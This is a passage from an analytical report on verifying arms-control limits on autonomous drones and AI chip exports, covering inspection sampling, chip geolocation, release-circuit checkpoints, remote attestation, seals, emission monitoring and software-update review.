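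All these figures assume that an inspector who examines a violating drone will recognise the violation. That is reasonable for an extra missile but not for a setting that can be changed. Suppose technicians usually restore the permitted program before inspectors arrive, so that examining a violating drone reveals the violation only one time in ten. Each of the 20 violating drones then has a 14% chance of being inspected and a 10% chance of being caught if inspected, which gives a 1.4% chance of being caught overall. The chance of catching at least one falls to about 1 − 0.986^20, or 25%.

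| Drones inspected, out of 1,000 | Chance of a find if every violation is visible | Chance if one in ten is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.5% | about 10% |
| 140 | 95% | about 25% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | about 64% |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 88% |

Even inspecting every drone would leave a 12% chance of missing the violation. The real chance could be higher, because the calculation assumes that each drone's settings are restored independently. If the technicians restore all 20 drones together and finish in time for nine visits in ten, a single visit has at most a 10% chance of detecting the violation, however many drones inspectors check. Reaching 95% would take 29 visits, even if inspectors examined every drone each time. Shorter notice would help more than a larger sample, because it leaves less time to restore the settings.

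An inventory backed by inspections can establish with good confidence how many declared drones a state has and where it keeps them, but it provides little information about the drones' operating mode between inspections.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Export controls on chips have given governments a large practical test of inventories, though not under a treaty. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and wants to know where chips sold elsewhere end up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Server makers, distributors and resellers can buy and sell a chip several times after it leaves the factory, and smugglers can divert it at each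 sale.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, acknowledged the smuggling of AI chips before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not say how many chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question of the hearings (2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

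Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five ways of locating chips: in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and one type of geolocation, based on "pings", met all four criteria. Pings were also cheaper. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

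A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

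The server also has to identify which chip is answering, so each chip signs its reply with a secret key. MIRI warns that existing chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, adds that the method provides limited information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. She suggests using it as a first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the operator could stage it or generate it with AI.

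As of December 2026, US law did not require such checks. The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips through inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements.

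On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips. The tool covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, while an estimated 450,000 or more had been smuggled in two years. Smugglers are unlikely to install it voluntarily. Huang conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

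Even if a registry has the correct serial numbers, the listed owner's name may also fail to show who controls the chips. McGuire describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company that passed to a newly created Singapore firm three weeks after the United States tightened its controls in 2023. It had no customers and little money, but obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. McGuire calls it a Chinese shell company, while Huang testified that he had not believed it was diverting chips to China.

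Avellar describes ownership checks, which search corporate filings for hidden links, and end-use checks, which compare a customer's stated purpose with its known business. End-use checks might expose a furniture company that orders 5,000 AI chips, but they would not show what a genuine cloud company computes. Avellar also notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology.

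The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips, and notes that the rule covers a change of use after export. A data centre can cross the threshold by signing up a new customer without moving any chips, and a location check would not detect the change.

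### Stocks that nobody declared

Sampling can only find violations among declared items. If a state declares 1,000 drones and hides another 200 in a warehouse, inspectors could examine every declared drone without learning of the rest. Baker recounts that international inspectors checking that states were not building nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite inspections, and governments then gave inspectors broader powers to investigate suspicious sites, often after tips from intelligence agencies.

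Hiding small drones is much easier than hiding a nuclear programme. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. President Putin said Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. At a rate of 4.5 million a year, the fleet of 2,000 in the earlier example would take about four hours to make. Small workshops assemble many of these drones from imported motors, cameras and circuit boards that are also used in civilian drones.

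Advanced chips also number in the millions. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year, with two processors in each package. But each package costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Its production records would give inspectors a total to compare with what states declare. If the records showed a million chips of one model and the declarations totaled 900,000, inspectors would know that 100,000 were missing, though not where they were.

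This comparison would work best for new chips. A government whose companies hold smuggled chips would have good reason to omit them from its baseline, unless the agreement promised not to punish past smuggling. TSMC's records would not cover chips made in a country's own factories, so inspectors would need access to those factories. A small hidden stock of chips would matter less than one of drones, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and inspectors can also look for undeclared data centres.

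No comparable records exist for small drones, and civilian production would make a complete count impractical even in peacetime. A treaty could require full inventories for large armed drones, which need airfields and specialised factories that satellites can observe. A declared inventory of small drones would mainly provide reference data for inspections and for investigations after an attack.

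## Inspecting a weapon for the ability to attack autonomously

If a treaty bans weapons able to attack autonomously, inspectors who find a declared drone at the right base must still establish that no computer on board can start an attack without a human order. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of past security agreements, suggests that AI agreements may require access to code as well as on-site inspections. Few governments would let foreigners read all the code in a weapon, so verification depends heavily on whether inspectors can reach a conclusion after reading only a small part of it.

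### Tracing the command to fire

Mittelsteadt notes that a weapon's software consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and weapon release, which an operating system coordinates. He compares this software to an iPhone's, noting that Apple would much rather show an outsider the code of the flashlight app than that of the whole operating system.

Under his scheme, the parties first agree which function humans must control and which subsystem carries it out. If a human must order each attack, that subsystem is the weapon release. The agreed subsystem becomes a *verification zone*, whose code and wiring inspectors may examine. The owner can put everything secret, including the operating system, into *quarantine zones*, which stay closed. Inspectors assume that these zones contain AI, so they don't need to look inside. They then trace every route by which an instruction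 can reach the weapon release. If any route begins in a quarantine zone, an AI might be sending the commands. If every route begins in an open subsystem that contains no AI, no AI on board can fire the weapon.

Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The weapon release is open to inspectors, while systems such as fuel management stay closed. Suppose two cables lead into the weapon release, one from the operator's radio link and one from a closed targeting computer. If the weapon release obeys a "fire" command from either cable, inspectors cannot confirm that a human is in the loop, even if the drone complies because the targeting computer never sends that command.

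Suppose the weapon release accepts the command to fire only from the radio link, and the owner lets inspectors examine the radio's software, which contains no AI. Inspectors can then confirm that the command must come from outside the drone, whatever the targeting computer contains.

The owner of the first drone could pass inspection by cutting the cable from the targeting computer, but then the computer could not tell the missiles where to fly. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests a *checkpoint*, a small program that checks every instruction to the weapon release. It might accept coordinates from the targeting computer but reject a "fire" command from it. The checkpoint would accept that command only with a digital signature, a piece of data that nobody can produce without the secret key in the operator's control station. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code instead of the targeting software.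 Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the checkpoint might slow the weapon down.

There is good evidence that a small program can keep the parts of a computer separate. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and hackers given control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer could not break out. A checkpoint could probably withstand hostile software on the same machine, as long as the hardware works as described and the drone runs the code that inspectors read.

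Most existing weapons were not designed this way. Mittelsteadt concedes that their subsystems are often too interconnected to separate easily, and expects states to introduce the changes gradually, in new weapons. The US Air Force is already separating some software for its own reasons, using a standard that lets different companies' autonomy software run on different aircraft, as the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes. In April 2026, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three autonomy programs during a three-hour flight. The standard connection between such programs and the aircraft would be a good place for a checkpoint, but it also makes swapping in a program that needs less human control easier.

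The scheme works less well for small attack drones, because many of them attack by flying into the target and exploding. They have no separate weapon release, and steering is part of the attack. To rule out an attack by AI, the owner would have to let inspectors examine the guidance software, which armies have good reason to hide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that an enemy with a copy of the recognition code could print a pattern on a tank that made the software classify it as an ostrich, or make a lamppost look like a tank. If the owner instead let inspectors examine only the circuit that arms the explosive, they could confirm that a human has to arm the drone, but not that a human chose what it hits.

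### Looking for chips and radios

Mittelsteadt also proposes looking for AI chips instead of inspecting software. These are processors that do many simple calculations at once, with fast memory and special circuits for the arithmetic that AI uses most. If the weapon release has no AI chip and no connection to a subsystem that might have one, an AI probably does not control it. In 2021 he expected most AI-controlled machines to be recognisable by their chips within five years, citing a McKinsey estimate that chips designed exclusively for AI would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems. But he recommended the method only as a first check and warned that ordinary processors might be enough to run the AI in small drones.

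That warning has proved more accurate than the forecast. YOLOv5n, a freely available program for recognising objects in images, has about 1.9 million weights and needs roughly 4.5 billion operations to process an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Halving the width and height cuts this to about 1.1 billion. Processing ten of these smaller images a second takes 11 billion operations a second, which a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, can do on its main processor without an AI chip. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would then get a new result every two metres.

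Mittelsteadt suggests that a weapon running on an ordinary processor may be too slow to be a real threat. That may be true of a fighter aircraft, but a drone that attacks parked trucks doesn't need to be very fast or reliable. Russell argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an army worried about failures could send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three would work 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2^3).

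Some autonomous weapons don't need image recognition. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives at the source. A ban on autonomous attack would cover it unless the treaty made an exception, but a search for AI chips could miss it.

Finding an AI chip in a drone is only weak evidence that the drone can attack autonomously. Phone makers began building AI circuits into their main processors in 2017, so a drone may have one because its manufacturer used a phone processor. It may also need one to steer itself in the final approach to a target that a human has marked. Kallenborn (2025) agrees in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the chip's presence is inconclusive, but considers its absence strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously.

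The strength of that evidence depends on how many autonomous drones lack such a chip. Suppose that 20% of a country's drones can attack autonomously, and that 95% of those have an AI chip, compared with 60% of the others. A drone without the chip then has only a 3% chance of being autonomous. But if only 60% of the autonomous drones have the chip, the chance stays at 20%, so checking for the chip doesn't help inspectors. A state that expects inspectors to look for AI chips has a reason to use ordinary processors in its autonomous drones.

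The search is more informative for large aircraft, which may have to process data from several sensors at high speed. But many permitted aircraft will also contain AI chips for navigation or sensing, so inspectors will often have to go back to tracing connections.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises another possibility, that the owner could prove a weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. The Raspberry Pi example shows how low those limits would have to be. Inspectors also cannot tell what a modern chip contains by looking at it. The Initiative knows of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical.

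Inspectors can also check whether a drone has a radio. Kallenborn argues that if a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, this is strong evidence that it operates autonomously. Inspectors would still need to check for a cable, because some drones receive commands through an optical fibre that unrolls behind them, and to rule out drones that fly to coordinates set by a human before launch. Finding a radio proves little, because autonomous software can run without using it.

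### A release circuit that needs a human signal

A treaty could make inspections easier by regulating how manufacturers build remotely operated weapons. In his evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Russell proposed an air gap (a physical separation) between a weapon's onboard computer and its firing circuits. He thought this would make it "impossible or close to impossible" to make the weapon autonomous just by changing its software.

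For a drone that drops bombs, the manufacturer could put a small circuit between the battery and the release hook, with its own receiver and no connection to the flight computer. When the operator presses a button, the control station sends a signed message containing the drone's number and the time. The circuit checks the signature and powers the release hook for a few seconds. Inspectors would need to see only this circuit, its receiver and its wiring. The circuit could use an old, simple chip, because single-layer chips with large features can be reliably imaged, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

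The easiest way to defeat the circuit is to run a wire around it, so that the flight computer can operate the hook directly. If this takes fifteen minutes per drone, 50 technicians could convert all 2,000 drones in the earlier example in one ten-hour day, compared with the four days they needed to load new software. Sealing the circuit inside each bomb's detonator would make the conversion much slower, because the technicians would have to replace the detonators. Inspectors would then also have to look for hidden stocks of unrestricted detonators.

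The owner could also copy the control station's secret key into the flight computer. The computer could then sign its own order and send it to the release circuit by radio, despite the air gap. To prevent this, the key would have to stay in a chip that even the owner could not extract it from, and inspectors would have to check the control stations too.

Even an intact circuit shows that a signal came from a station, but not that a human sent it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a remote automated system could send the command to fire. The weapon would then pass inspection anyway. The restriction would still have some value, because the weapon would depend on a link that an enemy could jam. Russell would also require the number of control stations to match the number of remotely operated weapons. That would make it harder to pass off a large autonomous fleet as a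 human-operated one, but a program could still operate every station.

Jamming also creates a problem for honest owners. If a drone needs a human order just before it strikes, the enemy can stop the attack by blocking the signal, but an earlier order gives the computer time to change targets. A drone flying at 30 metres a second can travel 1.8 kilometres on an order that stays valid for 60 seconds. A five-second limit reduces this to 150 metres, but then any jammer with a longer range can stop the drone. Armies that face heavy jamming are likely to insist on the longer limit, which would leave the computer considerable freedom to choose what to hit.

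### Protecting military secrets during an inspection

Baker expects protecting sensitive information to be as hard for AI treaties as it has been for nuclear ones. Arms control has two established ways of protecting it.

One is *managed access*, which lets the host restrict what inspectors see as long as they can still do their job. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. A drone's owner could similarly cover its camera, antennas and main computer, leaving only the release circuit and its wiring in view.

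Covering parts of a drone could hide a second cable to the weapon. A chemical inspector who is not allowed to see a control screen may still be able to test a sample for a banned substance, but a drone inspector has to establish that no such connection exists, which is hard when parts are covered. Managed access would therefore work best if the release circuit sat in its own box and every cable entered the box through one visible opening.

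The other method is an *information barrier*, a device that takes a sensitive measurement but shows inspectors only whether the object passed. The United Kingdom and Norway began developing one for nuclear warheads in 2007. It measured radiation from a closed container and showed the result only as a red or green light, because the detailed measurements could have revealed the weapon's design. A similar device for drones might analyse the closed targeting software and report only whether it could send a command to fire.

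Both sides would have to trust this device. The owner would worry that it was storing secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the owner had rigged it to show green. The parties could build several identical copies, then let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier for warheads around a processor from the 1970s, which is simple enough to examine and was made long before anyone could have planned to sabotage such a device.

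A barrier for software would be harder to build because it would have to determine what a complicated program could do, not just compare a measurement with an expected value. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes methods of inspecting weapons without revealing their secrets as speculative but theoretically possible. It notes that work on verification technology for the INF Treaty began years before the treaty was signed. Altmann suggests that states could jointly test equipment for inspecting autonomous weapons, as the United Kingdom and Norway did for warheads.

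### The dispute over proof in advance

Mittelsteadt argues for partial access, but Gubrud and Altmann hold that proving the absence of an autonomous option is "virtually impossible". In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, also called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

Gubrud and Altmann are right if the forbidden program could be anywhere and fire the weapon from there, as may be the case in many existing weapons. But if every command to fire has to pass through one readable checkpoint, a hidden targeting program cannot fire the weapon on its own. Mittelsteadt's scheme therefore proves only that an autonomous program cannot fire the weapon, and such a program could still be present. This would be enough for an aircraft that launches missiles on a human's order, provided that a human really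 sends the order. It would not be enough for a drone that is itself the weapon, because the program could steer the drone towards a different target once it is armed.

Mittelsteadt also assumes that states will keep their most sensitive technology out of the parts they open to inspectors. That seems plausible for a release hook, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. For example, an enemy who learned the release circuit's frequency would know what to jam. The Initiative considers it technically possible to show that AI cannot control a weapon's firing hardware, but doubts that states would tolerate the inspections. It rates the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. These ratings depend on politics as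 much as technology, so they could change if governments became more worried about autonomous weapons than about inspections.

Despite its technical doubts, the US commission recommended developing ways to verify future agreements and thought effective verification would probably be necessary, according to The Cipher Brief. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that the commission ruled out American participation in any binding prohibition partly because, it claimed, Russia and China could not be relied on to use such weapons ethically. Altmann observes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used supposed unverifiability as a pretext. Still, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also found it unclear what hardware-based verification would look like or how feasible it would be. It suggested that the manufacture of autonomous weapons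 might instead have a bottleneck that inspectors could monitor.

A sealed release circuit offers more lasting assurance than a software inspection, since to get around it the owner would have to alter every drone by hand instead of just changing the code. But the circuit would have to be part of the design from the start, and armies would have to accept the limits it places on attacks under jamming.

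## Detecting software changes after an inspection

Inspectors may trace every route to a drone's weapon release, but as Mittelsteadt points out, the owner can change the software as soon as they leave. At 500 drones a day, the technicians in the earlier example could reprogram all 2,000 in four days. Inspectors could try to detect such a change in four ways: by comparing hashes at the next visit, having a chip in the drone report which software is running, sealing the hardware, or measuring the electromagnetic signals that the processor gives off.

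### Comparing hashes at the next visit

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors hash the weapon's code, or only the parts the owner opened to them, before they leave and again at the next visit. A different hash shows that the code has changed.

Inspectors can't rely on the drone's own computer to calculate the hash, because a forbidden program could return the old hash. They would have to read the memory with separate equipment, which would briefly hold a copy of the secret software. An information barrier, like those developed for warheads, could read the memory and show inspectors only the hash.

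Even then, a match shows only what software was installed on the days of the two visits. If inspectors return after 90 days, and the technicians need four days to load a forbidden program and four to restore the approved one, the whole fleet could run the forbidden program for 82 days. With one day's warning, the technicians can restore only 500 drones, and hashing three drones chosen at random gives a 98% chance of finding at least one of the other 1,500. This works only if technicians have to handle each drone, because an owner who can load programs by radio might restore the whole fleet within hours.

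Even unchanged code can break the rule if the approved program contains a forbidden mode. Most small drones on both sides in Ukraine use open-source software such as Betaflight, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*. Betaflight's settings determine whether a drone that loses its radio link stops its motors and drops, holds a fixed throttle, or flies home by satellite navigation. The owner can change these settings without changing the code. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) warns that attackers can alter settings kept in unprotected memory, and recommends that drones check them before use. An inspector's hash should therefore cover the settings and, if the drone recognises targets, the model weights.

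Some autonomous modes depend on an input instead of a stored setting. If an approved program searches for targets by itself whenever the radio has been silent for three seconds, the operator can start this mode by switching off the transmitter, and a check of the code, settings and weights would find no change. Before approving a program, reviewers would have to find every input that could start an autonomous mode, such as a lost signal, a switch position, a location or a time of day. The treaty could then require the owner to remove those triggers, or at least to make the drone record them.

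### Reports signed by a chip

Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that hashes a weapon's code from time to time and broadcasts the result, so that inspectors don't have to visit. Phones and servers already use a similar method called *remote attestation*, in which a chip signs a report stating which software the device is running. *Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype that would let an aviation authority check a delivery drone's software.

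The process begins when the drone is switched on. A small program fixed in the chip checks the digital signature on the next program and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. Engineers call this secure boot. The Privaros processor has a protected part, which holds a secret key, and an ordinary part, which runs everything else. As the ordinary part starts up, the protected part hashes each piece of software and adds it to a chain:

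new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next file)

If the drone loads an operating system, a flight program and a settings file in that order, the final value depends on all three, and software that loads later cannot remove an earlier entry. The verifier then sends the drone a random number, and the protected part signs both the number and the final value. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with those of approved versions. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old, accurate report, an attack listed in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026).

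Regular reports would reveal a change much sooner than visits would. If every drone had to report daily, the treaty organisation (the international body that receives declarations and sends inspectors) could notice the first 500 conversions within about a day. The owner could still convert the other 1,500 in three more days, but not in secret.

However, drones with flat batteries would also fail to report. If 5% of the fleet is silent on an ordinary day, the owner could convert up to 100 drones without attracting attention. The treaty would need to specify how long a drone may stay silent before inspectors can ask to see it.

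An army would probably let its drones report only before take-off, because a transmission in flight can reveal a drone's position. Hashes taken at start-up do not cover later changes to a running program, and *Privaros* suggests extra protection for the core of the operating system while it runs. The drone's report also does not cover a second computer that the owner has added without connecting it to the signing chip.

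The report is trustworthy only if the chip that signs it keeps its key secret, since anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the drone and can work on the chip in its own laboratory, whereas ordinary computer security often assumes that the attacker is far away. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from recent Intel processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their forged reports passed Intel's own verification software. Intel does not claim that these protections withstand such physical attacks. The research concerned servers, but the chips in cheap drones are unlikely to be better protected.

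Other assessments are similarly cautious. The United Nations brief on frontier AI considers the confidential computing features of the newest AI chips unlikely to be secure against all states. It reports that experts' estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years to never. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that untrusted suppliers could weaken a chip before its owner receives it. They expect states to be able to circumvent checks built into chips until research makes substantial progress. The 2026 survey of drone traffic systems still lists bypassing secure boot and compromising the attestation infrastructure among known attacks.

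Each small drone would also need its own registered key, so the number of keys would be very large. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) puts Ukraine's production capacity at 10 million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes methods for checking a swarm collectively, which would reduce the number of reports but not the number of keys.

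### Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or reached a connector, without examining the software. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses thousands of them on containers of nuclear material and on its own cameras. The inside of its traditional metal seal has a random pattern of scratches, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photograph when inspectors bring the seal back.

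Seals would suit drones in storage. If a state keeps 1,500 of its 2,000 drones in sealed crates with their batteries removed, it cannot reprogram them without opening the crates. Electronic seals, which the IAEA also uses, would record when each crate was opened. Accidental breakage would leave some doubt. If rough handling breaks 2% of the seals each year, inspectors will find 30 seals broken by accident, and the state could try to pass off 30 conversions as accidents too.

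Drones in use are harder to seal because crews change batteries, replace parts and attach explosives. A seal could cover only the main circuit board and the socket for loading software, but it would be useless if the drone also accepted software by radio. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that a practised person could defeat most of them within minutes, using cheap tools and leaving no obvious trace.

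A stronger option is an enclosure that erases the secret key when someone opens it. Banks use them to protect card-payment keys. If a drone's signing chip and release circuit were inside one, an owner who opened it could no longer send valid reports. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for AI servers as something engineers still need to develop. An enclosure for a drone would also have to survive vibration and cold, and add little weight or cost to an aircraft that may cost a few hundred dollars.

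### Measuring a processor's emissions

A processor draws more or less current depending on the instructions it runs, and these changes produce weak radio signals known as Van Eck radiation. Mittelsteadt proposes fitting an inspected drone with a sensor that would learn the normal pattern of signals while the drone ran its approved software, then alert inspectors if the pattern changed, without needing to read any code. Citing research funded by DARPA, he writes that such a method detected malware more than 99% of the time, and that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

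*IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019) tested the detection of software changes only on three small programs running on a simple circuit board, using an antenna one to three metres away to record the board's signals. Of about 2,000 runs, 424 contained malicious code. In 402 of these, the code flooded a network with messages or encrypted data, and the method detected such attacks without false alarms. The other 22 contained a small modification of the program itself, which is closer to what a treaty violator might do. Detecting all 22 meant accepting false alarms on up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third.

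Many of the percentages above 99% in the study measure how often the method would rate a random infected run as more abnormal than a random clean one, not how many attacks it detected. Guessing would score 50%. The score fell to between 98% and 99% at three metres, and to 67% when the researchers added heavy artificial noise. Khan and colleagues also tested three small controllers, for a medical pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm, and detected every attack. But they acknowledge that larger programs are a problem because the baseline has to include nearly every path the program can take. Twenty nested yes-or-no decisions can produce more than a million paths.

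Later work has removed some of these limitations. *REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, tested detection on different copies of the same device, with plastic casings, near other electronics and over time. It detected over 99.9% of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Checking each of 2,000 drones once a day could still produce up to two false alarms a day.

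In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a Raspberry Pi 4, which has four processor cores, and suggested using it to inspect missiles and drones. Their method scored above 99.5% on the same kind of scale that Khan and colleagues used, but they tested only one kind of abnormal activity, a file search. They also fixed the processor's clock speed, which many devices vary to save power, and placed a tiny probe over each core, so inspectors would have to open the casing or use measurement sockets built in by the manufacturer.

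*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) favors measuring a chip's power use over its emissions, because emission readings are sensitive to noise and probe position. It proposes a quick test to select suspicious chips for closer examination. Such screening may be a more realistic role for either method in an arms inspection.

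All these methods check for departures from a trusted baseline. A hospital protecting its pump from hackers has every reason to record an honest baseline, but a state planning to cheat could include the forbidden mode in it, unless inspectors had already established what the software does. If the state adds the mode later, the sensor can detect it only when it runs, which may be during an attack far from any inspector. Replacing a model's weights would probably be harder to detect, because the processor carries out almost the same instructions with different numbers.

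### Approving updates during a war

Legitimate updates also change hashes and emissions, and drone software changes often in current wars. An article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences counts at least 25 Russian versions of such software, about four of which received regular updates in 2025. One Russian group released new versions every month or even every two weeks. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who says his country's companies improve their products every week, while European ones take three to five years to certify even minor upgrades.

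Other figures describe the technology as a whole. Open Forum's *Brains v brutality* reports that new battlefield technology in Ukraine stayed in service for about seven months in 2022 but four to six weeks by early 2025. Experts quoted by Breaking Defense earlier in the war said drones and jammers needed an upgrade about every eight weeks. The manufacturer has an incentive to overstate its speed, but weekly updates are a reasonable test of whether an approval system could keep up.

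Many updates respond to jamming, but some also affect human control. The Russian group changed its radio software so that drones would fly for longer after losing their signal, and removed the command that stops the motors in the air. Removing the command prevented Ukrainian forces from faking it to crash the drones, but also prevented the drones' own operators from stopping the motors, which led to some injuries. A reviewer would have to decide whether such a drone was still under sufficient human control.

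Suppose the treaty organisation keeps a list of hashes of approved software versions, and the 2,000 drones may run only those versions. The owner finishes a new version every Monday and submits it for review. The longer the review takes, the older the fleet's software will be.

| Time to review a version | Age of the newest approved version | Newer versions awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 to 9 days | None or one |
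| 14 days | 14 to 21 days | Two |
| 30 days | 30 to 37 days | Four or five |
| 9 months | About nine months | 38 or 39 |

A 30-day review could leave a new defence against jamming obsolete by the time drones were allowed to use it. Approval can take much longer. Open Forum quotes a Ukrainian developer who waited nine months for his own government to certify a mobile drone repair workshop, even though his team had written the criteria.

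Faster reviews need more staff. If each review takes ten working days of one person's time, four programs with weekly updates require 208 reviews a year and nine or ten full-time reviewers. Twenty-five such programs in one country would require about 60 reviewers.

A state at war is unlikely to give foreign reviewers a veto over updates, however quickly they work. Autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even a short delay to a navigation update could therefore mean more failed strikes. The report adds that target-recognition models need continuous updates to keep up with the enemy's camouflage. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Ukraine's military wants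 development to become even faster in 2027.

The owner might agree to approve its own updates, send a hash of each one to the treaty organisation before using it, and keep a copy of every version. Six months later, reviewers would choose one version in ten at random, check that the copy matched its hash, and examine it. By then the software would probably be out of date, so showing it to them would reveal less of military value. A single forbidden version would have a 10% chance of being examined, while a state that used ten would have a 65% chance of having at least one examined. This would deter repeated violations but would not stop a surprise attack.

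The treaty could also require advance approval only for changes to the part that enforces human control. On a drone that drops bombs, a release circuit that checks the operator's signed order may need few updates. The radio and navigation software could then change every week without approval, because neither could produce a valid order. This would not help with drones that attack by flying into their targets, because reviewers would have to approve the guidance software, which needs frequent updates.

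Both arrangements assume that the government knows which software its drones use. Schwennesen and colleagues found that volunteers, companies and combat units all modify Ukrainian drones, sometimes immediately before use. Russian units probably still get the modified radio software through the messaging app Telegram, although the software's developers say they have stopped working on it. A government could sincerely declare a list of approved versions while its soldiers flew drones running other versions.

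## Establishing after an attack whether a human was in control

Inspectors who cannot tell which software a drone is running can still investigate whether a person ordered a particular attack. Gubrud and Altmann built their 2013 proposal around this kind of check, which depends on records that the attacking state keeps and later hands over. Without those records, investigators have to rely on wreckage, radio signals and the visible pattern of the attack.

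### Sealing the record of an attack

Under the scheme, the operator's console would record each attack, including the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands the operator gave, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest storing these codes in physical keys that the two people must guard at all times and without which the weapon will not work. The state would keep the part of the recording that covers target selection and the order to attack.

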